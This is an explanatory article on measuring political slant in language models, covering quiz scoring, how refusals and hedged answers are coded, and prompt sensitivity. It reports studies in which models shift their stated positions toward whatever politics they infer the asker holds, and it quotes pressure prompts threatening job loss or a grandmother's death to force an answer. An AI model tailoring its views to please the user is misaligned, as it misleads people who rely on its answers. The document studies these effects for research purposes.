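# Separating Ideology from Hedging Style When Measuring Political Slant in Language Models

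## How political quizzes are scored and given to language models

A language model has a political slant if its outputs systematically favour one political side. Language models are programs that write text by predicting one word or piece of a word after another, and the chatbots that people now ask about taxes, elections and immigration run on them. Researchers have been trying to measure slant since shortly after ChatGPT appeared, usually by giving a model a political quiz written for people and scoring its answers. But a model whose answers rarely take a side, or are always softened, can get the same score as a model whose positions are centrist.

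An *expressed position* is the side a model takes on an issue, when it takes one. A model shows *slant* when many of its expressed positions lean the same way. A *response style* is a habit of answering that does not depend on what the question is about, such as agreeing with everything. None of these terms implies that the model has beliefs. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of work that applies psychological testing to these systems, similarly treats a trait as a systematic pattern in the responses and makes no claim about an inner state behind it.

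### The Political Compass

The Political Compass, online since 2001, is the quiz that appears most often in this literature. Respondents mark each of 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people", as *strongly disagree*, *disagree*, *agree* or *strongly agree*. There is no neutral option and no way to decline. The site then reports two coordinates, an economic one from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social one from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

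The scoring is a plain sum. For each axis,

$$C = b + \sum_{q=1}^{62} w_q(a_q),$$

where $a_q$ is the option the respondent picked for statement $q$, $w_q(a_q)$ is the number of points that option carries on the axis, and $b$ is a constant. The weights $w$ are proprietary, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked them out from outside. They generated 372 random sets of answers, submitted each to the public site, wrote down the coordinates that came back, and fitted a linear model to 322 of them. On the 50 they had held back, the model's predictions missed the official coordinates by about 0.003 points.

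In their reconstruction, 18 statements count only towards the economic axis and 43 only towards the social axis. The remaining statement, on whether a free market needs curbs on monopolies, affects neither score because all four answers are scored the same. Moving from one extreme option to the other shifts the coordinate by 1.11 points for an average economic item and by 0.47 for an average social item. Both axes therefore span about 20 points (18 × 1.11 and 43 × 0.47), the full width of the scale. Because the economic axis has fewer than half as many items, each answer moves the score more and chance has a larger effect. By the same reconstruction, answering at random gives an economic score with a standard deviation of about 2 points, against about 1.2 on the social axis. An economic score of −1.5 from a single run is therefore weak evidence of political slant.

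The direction of the statements also affects the score. Agreement counts as left on nine economic items and right on the other nine, while the social items split 12 to 31. A respondent who gives the same extreme answer to every statement therefore scores zero on the economic axis, but on the social axis 19 items have nothing to offset them, which moves the score by roughly 4.5 points (19 times half of 0.47). Debevc and colleagues report 4.36 for a model that always picks the same end of the scale. That is about as far from the centre as many published results for real models, even though the answers reflect no political view.

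### Giving the quiz to a model

A person taking a political quiz reads the statements in order and clicks on answers, but researchers have to give the statements to a language model through prompts. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) is a good example of how to do this because it describes every step. Rozado sent each statement to the model in a separate call with an empty chat history, so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. Each prompt contained an opening phrase, the statement, the list of allowed answers and a closing phrase telling the model to choose one. Rozado drew the opening and closing phrases at random from prepared sets, in case any single wording biased the answers.

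A model replies in text, sometimes several sentences long, but the quiz needs one of four options. Rozado used a second model, GPT-3.5, to match each reply to an allowed answer. On a sample of 119 replies from chat models, its matches agreed with his own reading 93% of the time. It found no valid answer in 33% of GPT-4's replies, mostly because the reply stated that the model had no political preferences. Whenever a reply had no valid answer, the script repeated the question, up to ten times. Language models also sample words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Rozado therefore ran every test ten times per model and averaged the results.

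There is a way to avoid the parsing. If the researcher can see the probabilities the model assigns to its next word, the reply itself becomes unnecessary. Debevc and colleagues ended each prompt where the answer letter should come, took the probabilities of the four letters, rescaled them to add up to one, and computed the expected coordinate

$$E[C] = b + \sum_{q}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_{qk}\,w_q(k),$$

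with $p_{qk}$ the probability of option $k$ on statement $q$. This removes the sampling noise. It also removes any chance for the model to refuse or qualify, because the calculation ignores every continuation other than the four letters.

### What the quizzes have found

Reports that ChatGPT gave left-leaning answers to political quizzes appeared soon after its release. Rozado's study made this look like a general pattern among chatbots. He gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models in December 2023 and January 2024. On the Political Compass, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, with standard deviations of 1.74 and 1.63 across models. Most of the other tests also found a left lean, but the Nolan Test classified most of the same models as centrist. That could mean the Nolan Test is flawed, or that the results of all 11 tests should be treated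 with caution.

All 24 models are now outdated, but newer models lean in the same direction. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, ran the 62 statements on six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a scale from −2 to +2, all six scored left of centre, from −0.42 for Llama 4 Maverick to −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then added a short phrase before each question in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. GPT-5 moved from about −1.07 to +0.47, and five of the six models crossed to the right of the midpoint. A phrase identifying the asker as a progressive Democrat changed the answers very little. When asked what answer the person behind a prompt with neither phrase wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic-leaning option 75% of the time. The models do lean left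 under the usual prompt, but part of that lean looks like accommodation to whoever the model infers is asking, and the size of that part can't be determined from a quiz score alone.

Studies that drop the multiple-choice format mostly find a slant in the same direction. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) looked at which arguments eight models bring up, put first and develop when they write freely about a controversial topic, and placed all eight in the libertarian-left quadrant. Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Washington Post, 2026) put political questions to the models behind the main chatbots. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that in that test, Claude Opus 4.8 offered only left-leaning arguments in 43% of cases and both sides in the other 57%. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI,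 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones.

Grok is the model that studies disagree on. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites some evaluations that place it with the left-leaning majority and another that found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had eight models act out political scenarios and scored them from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven scored clearly on the liberal side, while Grok averaged −7.81, which is too close to zero to count as a lean in either direction.

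### Habits of answering that look like politics

Survey researchers worked on a version of this problem long before language models, because people also have answering habits that affect their scores. Some respondents agree with whatever statement they are given, a habit called acquiescence. Others choose the middle of the scale, out of caution or to avoid thinking about the question. Some tick "don't know" or skip the question. In a thesis on websites that match voters to parties, Bruinsma found that phrasing a statement positively or negatively changed people's answers and even which party the site matched them with. Users also did not always use the response categories as intended.

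On the Political Compass, agreeing with everything pushes the social score several points off centre, as the arithmetic above shows, but does not change the economic score. The test has no middle option, so a model that prefers the middle chooses *agree* or *disagree* instead of *strongly agree* or *strongly disagree*. This pulls its score towards zero even though no answer changes sides.

The answer options don't include having no opinion. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, an early rebuttal of the quiz results, asked GPT-4 for its view on each of the 62 statements without offering options, and GPT-4 refused on 52 of them. When the prompt included options to pick from, it gave a direct response about 80% of the time. Whoever scores the quiz must decide what number to assign to a refusal, and that decision can change the final score.

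### What a score near zero can mean

There are at least three ways for a model to look moderate. It may hold centrist positions: mild answers, some leaning left and some right. It may have no positions, in the sense that its answers have nothing to do with the statements, because it is guessing or likes the letter A. Or it may take strong positions that cancel out, for instance nine economic answers at the far left and nine at the far right, which add up to roughly zero. The Compass prints the same point for all of these. (Since every option on every item counts towards one side or the other, even a perfect centrist gets to zero by cancellation, just in smaller steps.)

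Debevc and colleagues tried to examine the answers behind the total score using two measures. *Extremeness* is the share of statements on which the model's most probable answer is one of the two *strongly* options. *Directional agreement*, for a model with no assigned role, is the share of statements on which its most probable answer is left or libertarian. Answers unrelated to the statements' content give 0.50 on both. Here are their results for the smallest and largest of Google's open Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters.

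| Model and instruction | Extremeness (economic / social) | Directional agreement (economic / social) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, no role | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B, no role | 0.61 / 0.57 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to be a centrist | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.71 |

The small model scores near the centre of the Compass but does not answer like a centrist, since it picks strong answers most of the time, in no particular direction. These two numbers alone would fit a model with strong views that happen to balance, though the rest of the experiment makes that unlikely. Debevc and colleagues repeated the quiz with the options and the answer letters in reversed order, which averages out any bias towards a position or a letter, and they also told the model to play a left-wing or right-wing character. Its directional agreement stayed at 0.50 whichever character it was told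 to play. The most direct check would be to reorder the options and see whether the model gives the same answer to the same statement, as it should if it holds real but opposing positions rather than guessing.

The bottom row is probably more important for current systems. Telling the large model to be a centrist cut its strong answers by more than half but barely changed the direction of its answers. Its score moves towards zero because it answers *agree* where it used to answer *strongly agree*. The coordinates alone would suggest that the model had moderated its politics, although most of the change was in its tone.

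Cancellation probably occurs in practice too. In *PoliticsBench*, Grok's scores averaged near zero but had a standard deviation of 30.83, against 12.98 for Claude, so individual scores were often far from zero. The spread could be noise, or Grok could be firmly conservative in some scenarios and firmly liberal in others. A near-zero average alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model takes centrist positions, no positions, or strong positions that cancel.

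### Why governments and developers need to know

A US executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" includes being accurate and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be nonpartisan and that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order does not specify a test for either principle.

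The White House budget office (OMB) followed with the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which lets agencies ask a vendor for the results of bias evaluations the vendor has run, such as tests with matched pairs of political prompts. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. A purchasing clause that became mandatory on 19 October 2026 also reserves the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". The legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase means (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

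A developer may be able to bring its model's score on such a test closer to zero either by changing which sides the model takes or by training it to qualify more and commit less. OpenAI's own evaluation shows how easily these two changes can be confused. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, the company tested its models with 500 questions on 100 topics and found 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models. One of the most common forms of bias it counted was the model expressing a personal opinion, so a model that stopped offering opinions would count as less biased, whichever way those opinions leaned.

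## How refusals and hedged answers are turned into numbers

Scoring a quiz requires a number for each item, but language models often give replies that have no obvious number. A model may *refuse*, declining the request or declining to take a position. It may also *hedge*, answering with qualifications, counter-arguments or statements of uncertainty that weaken or hide a position. Researchers have five main options: drop the item, code it as the midpoint, ask again until the model picks a side, use a classifier to pick the nearest side, or report the lowest and highest scores that the missing answers allow.

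### A worked example

In a hypothetical 40-item quiz, a left-leaning answer counts −1, a right-leaning answer counts +1, and the score is the average. Model A answers every item, 28 left and 12 right. Model B answers 7 items left and 3 right, and hedges on the other 30. Model C would score 0 if it answered every item, with 20 left and 20 right, but it refuses 15 of the items on which it would lean right. The researcher sees only its 20 left answers, 5 right answers and 15 refusals.

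| Model | Left / right / no side | Drop | Midpoint | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 / 12 / 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| B | 7 / 3 / 30 | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.85 to +0.65 |
| C | 20 / 5 / 15 | −0.60 | −0.375 | −0.75 to 0 |

With $L$ left answers, $R$ right answers and a share $h$ of the $n$ items without a side, the columns are

$$S_{\text{drop}} = \frac{R-L}{R+L}, \qquad S_{\text{mid}} = \frac{R-L}{n} = (1-h)\,S_{\text{drop}}, \qquad S_{\text{mid}} - h \;\le\; S \;\le\; S_{\text{mid}} + h.$$

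The middle formula, midpoint coding, matters most for comparing models because it multiplies the score by the share of items on which the model took a side. More hedging therefore shrinks the score even if no expressed position changes. If Model B's 30 hedged answers would have split 7 to 3 like its other answers, B is as slanted as A, and midpoint coding hides three quarters of that slant. Model C has no slant over the 40 items, but because it refused selectively, both dropping and midpoint coding produce a clear one.

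### What each rule takes for granted

Dropping an item is safe if the model would have split the missing answers in the same proportions as the ones it gave. Researchers also drop people's answers. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared models with 192 elected Swiss politicians and discarded the politicians' neutral answers on questions that had a neutral option. Dropping a few answers does little harm, but dropping many can leave a score based on very few. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) counted how often a model chose the left, chose the right or refused. One set of results for Germany was 23, 2 and 75, and one for Sweden was 2, 0 and 98. Dropping the refusals would give Germany −0.84 and Sweden −1.00, the most left-wing score possible, based on only two answers. Coding refusals as the midpoint would give −0.21 and −0.02. The study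 sensibly kept refusal as a separate outcome.

Some researchers drop whole models instead. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) excluded four models that refused more than 25% of the items on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters to candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the most, at 83.6%. Excluding these models skews the sample toward those that more readily take sides. A model's refusal rate can also change with the prompt. On Swiss referendum questions in German, Gemini refused 98% of the time when the prompt was brief and 13% when it included the full context.

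Midpoint coding scores a reply that takes no side as halfway between the sides. Whether that is reasonable depends on the reply, and coders can disagree about it without noticing. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two judge models (language models that classify or score another model's answers) labelled each answer before scoring its stance, and refusals got no stance score. In a sample of 700 answers, these labels excluded 555 from stance scoring, of which 527 were refusals. A human coder had scored the same 555 answers from 0 to 10 and placed nearly all of them at or near the midpoint, with 347 at 5 and 203 at 6. The human's scores can therefore be compared with the judges' only on the other 145 answers.

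Asking again can fill in missing answers. If each of Rozado's ten attempts failed with a probability of 33%, his average for GPT-4, practically no item would stay blank. However, the recovered answers may not be the right ones. They are right if Model C leans the same way on an item every time but sometimes declines to answer. Retrying will then recover its right-leaning answers and move its score to 0, the correct value.

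Now suppose that C is equally likely to lean left or right on each attempt at an item, and that it declines three quarters of the time when it leans right. Out of 100 attempts, about 50 produce a left answer and about 12 or 13 produce a right one. The first usable answer is therefore left 80% of the time, and the expected score is −0.60, the same as when refusals are dropped. Allowing more attempts doesn't change this, and retrying also misrepresents what users get, since a model that refuses nine times and answers on the tenth is recorded as having answered.

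A classifier can assign a whole reply to the side it most resembles. This assumes that the hedged text has a direction and that the classifier can detect it. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) uses a more careful version for essays, blog posts and other texts that users ask models to write. It has six labels: *only pro*, *mostly pro*, *neutral/ambivalent*, *mostly con*, *only con* and *refusal*. A text that argues for one side with a small caveat gets a "mostly" label, so the hedge is recorded. Two of the researchers labelled 500 responses by hand and disagreed on only 14. Against these labels, the best of 13 language models achieved a macro F1 of 0.77, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, averages over the labels and has a maximum of 1. Merging "only" with "mostly" raised the score to 0.88. The classifier almost never confused pro with con, so its main weakness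 was in telling hedged texts from unhedged ones, which is a serious problem for researchers who want to separate out hedging.

The classifier can also have the option of recording that a reply takes no side. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, let models respond freely to 105 political statements and had another model sort the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". The sorting model put 92.55% of the replies from an old version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, in the last category, and 55.02% of those from a small Llama model. Wachter and colleagues then modelled declining and taking sides as two separate traits, and concluded that such models are much less ideologically biased than earlier studies had suggested. That conclusion goes too far for ChatGPT, because such a high rate of declining shows how rarely the model engaged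 and leaves the direction of its unstated positions almost entirely unknown.

Reporting bounds requires the weakest assumption, that every missing answer would have fallen somewhere on the scale, but it produces a wide range. The range has width $2h$, so ChatGPT's 92.55% would leave a range covering more than nine tenths of the scale. The range excludes zero only if one side's lead is larger than the number of missing answers. Model B's range therefore includes zero, since the lead is 4 and 30 answers are missing.

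*Framing the Narrative* (2026) used several rules for handling non-answers when it measured how much models' answers shift between a user biography with liberal views and one with conservative views. Coding non-answers as neutral gave a gap of 0.551, and using only answers recovered by retrying gave 0.472, both close to the study's main estimate. The study also calculated worst-case bounds by assigning the remaining missing answers in the most damaging way.

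Bounds can mislead when they are read by how lopsided the missing answers would have to be to bring the score to zero. For Model B, 17 of the 30 hedged answers would have to lean right, barely more than half. For Model C, all 15 would. By that test, the case for a left slant looks stronger for C than for B, although only B has one.

### When the reason for declining is the answer itself

Statisticians describe Model C's refusals as *nonignorable missingness*. The answers are missing for a reason that depends on what they would have been, so leaving them out distorts the estimate. Let $Y$ be the answer the model would give and $M = 1$ mean that it declines. Dropping does no harm if

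$$P(M=1 \mid Y=\text{left}) = P(M=1 \mid Y=\text{right}).$$

For Model C the left side of this equation is 0 and the right side is 15/20, or 0.75. Among the answers the researcher sees, the share that lean right is therefore

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.20,$$

although the true share is 0.50.

Some uneven refusal can be corrected. A model might decline half of all immigration items, regardless of which way it would have answered them, and answer everything else. The researcher knows each item's topic, so they can correct the score by giving the remaining immigration answers double weight. This doesn't work for Model C, because its refusals depend on the answers it would have given, and those are missing. A Model D might favour the left on 32 items and the right on 8, but decline 12 of the first group and 3 of the second. Like C, it would produce 20 left answers,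 5 right answers and 15 refusals, but its true score is −0.60. The coded answers alone can't distinguish C from D, so the researcher needs other evidence, such as responses to the same request in versions that favour opposite sides.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) measured refusals using matched prompts about international conflicts. GPT-OSS-120B fully refused in 21.1% of responses and Qwen3.5-122B in 22.2%. (Qwen also partially refused in 21.2% of responses, while GPT-OSS-120B never did.) The similar rates of full refusal hide a difference in how the models treated matched prompts. GPT-OSS-120B fully refused only one version of a pair in 3.8% of cases, compared with 18.0% for Qwen. The 18.0% does not prove a slant, because Qwen could have refused each side equally often.

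The same problem comes up with people. *Survey Transfer Learning* (2025) found that party, race, education and similar variables poorly predicted who would choose "neither agree nor disagree" on questions about racial resentment, and described these answers as missing not at random (nonignorable missingness). Poor prediction is weak evidence for that, since answers given at random would also be hard to predict.

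### What people mean by the middle option

Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether choosing the midpoint of a scale counts as taking a position. In *Adolescents' Midpoint Responses on Likert-Type Scale Items*, Raaijmakers, van Hoof and colleagues (2000) asked young people in the Netherlands about politics twice, three years apart. The items had five levels of agreement, and some also had the option "haven't thought about it yet". Respondents who picked that option the first time were more likely than chance would predict to choose the midpoint the second time, and less likely to choose either side. The reverse move was rarer than chance would predict. If the two options were interchangeable, both moves should have been equally likely relative to chance.

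Raaijmakers and colleagues concluded that the midpoint sometimes means neutral and sometimes undecided. A neutral answer should be scored in the middle, and an undecided one should be treated as missing. They recommended calculating the score both ways, because the questionnaire can't show which one a respondent meant. This is good advice for language models too. It would reveal the problem with Model B, whose two scores are far apart, but it wouldn't correct the result for Model C, whose two scores are −0.60 and −0.375 when its true score is 0.

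Ambivalence is a third possibility. *Coping with Ambivalence* (Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar, 2002) reports six studies of how removing the neutral option changes consumers' judgments. Without it, respondents came to favour whichever option was better on the more important attribute, and the effect was larger for options with strong good and bad features than for options that were average on everything. The side people choose when forced may therefore reflect the consideration that weighs most once they have to simplify, which isn't necessarily their overall view. Models may behave differently from consumers, but the result is a reason to doubt that retrying or picking the nearest side uncovers a position that already existed.

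*Neither agree nor disagree* lists further reasons for choosing the middle, including indifference and objecting to the terms of the question. *Modeling within- and between-person differences in the use of the middle category* proposes a statistical model in which a middle answer can be either a neutral position or a non-response. A simpler approach is often possible with language models, because their replies contain more than a ticked box. "I don't have political opinions", "the evidence is mixed" and "both sides have a point" are different answers, and a researcher can record which one the model gave before scoring any of them as zero.

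### Are chatbots in the middle of Swedish politics?

Chalmers University of Technology's press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (October 2026) announced the results of a study of almost 150,000 texts by six models. According to the release, the researchers classified the texts as neutral, positive or negative towards a political proposal and compared them with the parties' positions. The models usually ended up in the middle of Swedish politics, and only Grok stood out. Karlgren's (2026) headline about the study in *Forskare* called the chatbots supporters of the Centre Party.

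*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the release, is more cautious. It combined 107 proposals, mostly from Swedish voter guides, with 77 writing tasks. Each prompt had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for a total of 148,302 prompts across the six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into the six IssueBench labels, and human coders had not finished checking its labels. To get a model's position on an issue, Bruinsma and colleagues left out refusals (only 0.9% of all texts), scored the five stance labels from +2 (*only pro*) to −2 (*only con*), with 0 for neutral texts, and averaged the scores. The party comparison uses only the neutral prompts on 97 issues, so it rests on fewer than 45,000 texts.

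In one of the paper's examples, the treatment of neutral texts affects the score much more than the treatment of refusals. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts that were only pro, 1 mostly pro, 25 neutral, 17 mostly con and 20 only con, and refused three times. The published score is −0.459. Coding the refusals as midpoints changes it to −0.442, while coding all three as only con gives −0.519 and coding them as only pro gives −0.364. Dropping the neutral texts gives −0.694.

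The table helps show how far "in the middle" reflects neutral texts. It gives the number of issues, out of 107, on which at least half of a model's texts had the same label, and the average distance to the nearest and farthest of the eight parties.

| Model | Neutral majority | Pro majority | No majority | Nearest party | Farthest party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 77 | 7 | 23 | 1.52 | 1.78 |
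| Gemini | 43 | 27 | 37 | 1.49 | 1.79 |
| Claude | 31 | 21 | 55 | 1.48 | 1.79 |
| Mistral | 22 | 31 | 54 | 1.45 | 1.81 |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 38 | 58 | 1.45 | 1.82 |
| Grok | 9 | 50 | 48 | 1.49 | 1.92 |

Neutral texts explain most of GPT's distance from the parties. They can't explain most of DeepSeek's, because it wrote mostly neutral texts on only 11 issues, yet its distances are much like GPT's. The distance measure is therefore bad at distinguishing models that write mostly neutral texts from models that don't. Party positions in the study are −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0, so a model that wrote only neutral texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, as all six models are. Its nearest party would be the one with the fewest strong positions, regardless of their direction.

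DeepSeek and the others seem to reach the middle for a different reason. No model had a con majority on any issue, although the proposals include both left-wing and right-wing ones. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.827 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.789 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, which point in opposite political directions. This looks like a tendency to agree with any statement presented. The prompts probably encourage it, because the paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already favors one side. Support for left-wing proposals and for right-wing ones then cancels out over the whole list.

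The claim that no model clearly favours a party holds up in the sense that no difference between a model's distances to two parties stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Social Democrats were nominally closest to all six models. The Centre Party tied with them only for GPT, the model that wrote mostly neutral texts.

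## How forced answers and question wording change the result

In the Swedish study, the phrasing of the prompts probably pushed the models towards agreement, and phrasing affects quiz scores too. The same model can get a different score because the researcher changed the answer format, the instruction or the statement, or because the model happened to sample different words. Researchers use the term *prompt sensitivity* when wording, option order or format changes a model's answer even though the question means the same thing.

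### Four sources of variation

One Political Compass statement is that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support. A researcher can vary the answer format, by offering four options or asking for a paragraph; the wording of the instruction, by asking for the model's "opinion" or its "view"; and the wording of the item, by replacing "society's support" with "welfare". Even if all three stay the same, random sampling may make the model agree on one run and disagree on the next.

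Debevc and colleagues separated chance from the effects of the prompt with a standard identity. For a Compass coordinate $C$ and a prompt configuration $s$,

$$\operatorname{Var}[C] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Var}(C \mid s)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big).$$

The variation in a model's score has two parts. The first is the variation due to chance under a fixed prompt, averaged over prompts. The second is how much the expected score varies from one prompt to another. The study sampled 300 configurations for each model and setting, varying the language, the instruction, the answer labels, the option order and several other features. The 62 statements stayed the same apart from translation, so the second part leaves out most of the effect of how the statements are worded.

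The distinction matters because repetition reduces only one of the terms. If a researcher draws $m$ prompts at random and runs each $n$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{m} + \frac{V_{\text{chance}}}{mn}.$$

Suppose prompt wording and random variation between runs each have a standard deviation of 1 point. The average score from running one prompt 100 times then has a standard deviation of about 1.00, while the average from running ten differently worded prompts ten times each has one of 0.33. Rozado's practice of drawing new opening and closing phrases for each prompt is therefore much better than repeating one wording.

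Chance seems to be the easiest of the four sources to deal with. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) varied three settings that control how a model picks its words, including temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Across four small open models, only one setting significantly changed average Compass scores, and only for one model. Changing the prompt strongly affected economic scores and had a less consistent effect on social scores. Similar averages don't show that single runs agree, however. In *Framing the Narrative*, which repeated its questions five times, multiple-choice answers from Qwen 3.6 27B contradicted each other in up to 17.0% of cases, compared with at most 8.7% for the other nine models.

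### Forcing an answer

The best-known demonstration of how forced answers and question wording change the result is now mostly of historical interest because its models are long outdated. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed the 12 studies they could find that had given the Political Compass to language models by February 2024. Ten used *forced choice* prompts, which are designed to make the model pick exactly one of the listed options. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and only three checked robustness beyond repeating the same prompts. In one of those three, GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist when the researchers negated the statements, as would happen if it tended to agree with both versions.

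Röttger and colleagues then gave the 62 statements to ten models, with temperature set to zero to remove the effect of chance. When the prompt listed the options but didn't require a choice, every model often failed to give a valid answer. Four models never gave one, and the model that gave the most, a version of Mistral 7B, did so for 75.8% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. Of these, 95 emphasized that the model could not express an opinion, 63 contained arguments for both sides, 22 contained arguments for one side, and only 6 were outright refusals. The Compass has no way to record the direction of the 22 one-sided answers.

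Next they added four increasingly forceful instructions: to answer only with the label, to pick an option, to pick one or the user would lose their job, and to pick one or the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The two versions of GPT-4 gave almost no valid answers under any of these. The GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time. The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but not with those that mentioned bad consequences. Two studies that used different instructions could therefore have scored different sets of models on different statements.

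In the last experiment, Röttger and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options and asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write their opinion on each statement, for example as a blog post, while still telling them to take a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in writing, and no statement shifted in the opposite direction.

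Most of these changes on the economic axis went from left to right (66.6% for GPT-3.5 and 70.0% for Mistral), and most on the social axis went from authoritarian to libertarian (84.6% and 69.2%). These percentages are based on few statements. They match 4 of 6 economic and 11 of 13 social changes for GPT-3.5, and 7 of 10 and 9 of 13 for Mistral. Every change was from agreeing to disagreeing, so the simplest explanation is that response style differs between the formats. A model that already rejects most right-wing economic statements has mainly left-wing ones left to reject, so a greater readiness to disagree would make it look more right-wing without any change in its politics.

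### Rewording the instruction

Röttger and colleagues also kept the statements and answer options fixed and changed only the wording of the question. Mistral scored (−3.6, −5.2) when asked for its "perspective" on the statements and (−6.0, −3.5) when asked how it "perceives" them, where the first number is the economic score. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it perceives the statements and (−3.2, −4.4) when asked to state its opinion. These shifts are larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Compass site's chart for the 2020 election. Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant, so the direction of their slant was much more stable than its size.

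Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, varied the opening instruction and the statement together. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass and from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. GPT-4 wrote two more versions of each, one reworded and one reversed to express the opposite political view. The researchers combined these three versions with ten openings, ranging from none to a request to rate agreement from 1 to 5, which gave 30 prompts per statement. Three runs on each of 11 models produced 88,110 answers. A classifier labelled the written answers as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated, and the researchers discarded labels with less than 90% confidence, which removed about a third of the data.

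The effect of the opening depended on how far developers had trained the model. A *base model* has only learned from text, while an *instruction-tuned* model has had further training to follow requests and behave as intended. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when the opening asked for its opinion and strongly right when the opening asked it to "please respond". A study with a single opening could have reported either result, although base models' scores are uncertain because they often gave unusable answers. No opening moved the instruction-tuned models to the right side of the spectrum. Among these models, GPT-3.5's score changed the most.

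Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 caused the largest shifts, and they followed no pattern across models. Forced-choice scores therefore can't be corrected afterwards by subtracting a constant, and a ranking of models can change with the answer format.

### Rewording the statement

The reversed statements in the study by Faulborn and colleagues are there to catch models that agree with everything. For the statements that favour side $d$, let $A_d$, $D_d$ and $N_d$ be the numbers of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral answers. The score is

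$$B_d = \frac{A_d - D_d}{A_d + D_d + N_d}, \qquad \text{slant} = \frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{left}}}{2},$$

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with every statement has $B_{\text{left}} = B_{\text{right}} = 1$ and so scores zero. This removes the effect of indiscriminate agreement on the direction of the score. It doesn't remove the effect of hedging, because neutral answers stay in the denominator and pull the score towards zero, just as midpoint coding does.

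Two items on welfare show why relying on a single wording is risky. GPT-3.5 agreed with the Compass statement that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, which counts as a right-wing answer. It also agreed with a World Values Survey statement that the government should take more responsibility for ensuring that everyone is provided for, which counts as left-wing. Faulborn and colleagues present these as opposite responses produced by the framing of the statements. They may be right, but the two answers are compatible, since many people favour a generous welfare state that expects the able to work. A model that agreed with anything that sounded reasonable would also give both answers. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need GPT-3.5's answers to the reversed version of each statement.

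The choice of questionnaire also changed overall scores. GPT-3.5 looked more left-wing on the Compass than on the World Values Survey, and Faulborn and colleagues concluded that the Compass exaggerates its bias. They have good reason to trust the survey more, because its developers documented how they built it. But the two questionnaires also cover different issues, so part of the gap may reflect real differences in GPT-3.5's answers across those issues.

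*Framing the Narrative* tests recent models more cleanly, using matched questions that differ only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Among seven open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), changing the term reversed the model's side in 24.0% of pairs when answers were multiple-choice and 9.8% when they were written. For three closed models, the figures were 7.3% and 1.2%. Most of the closed models' multiple-choice reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which reversed in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reversed in at most 0.9%.

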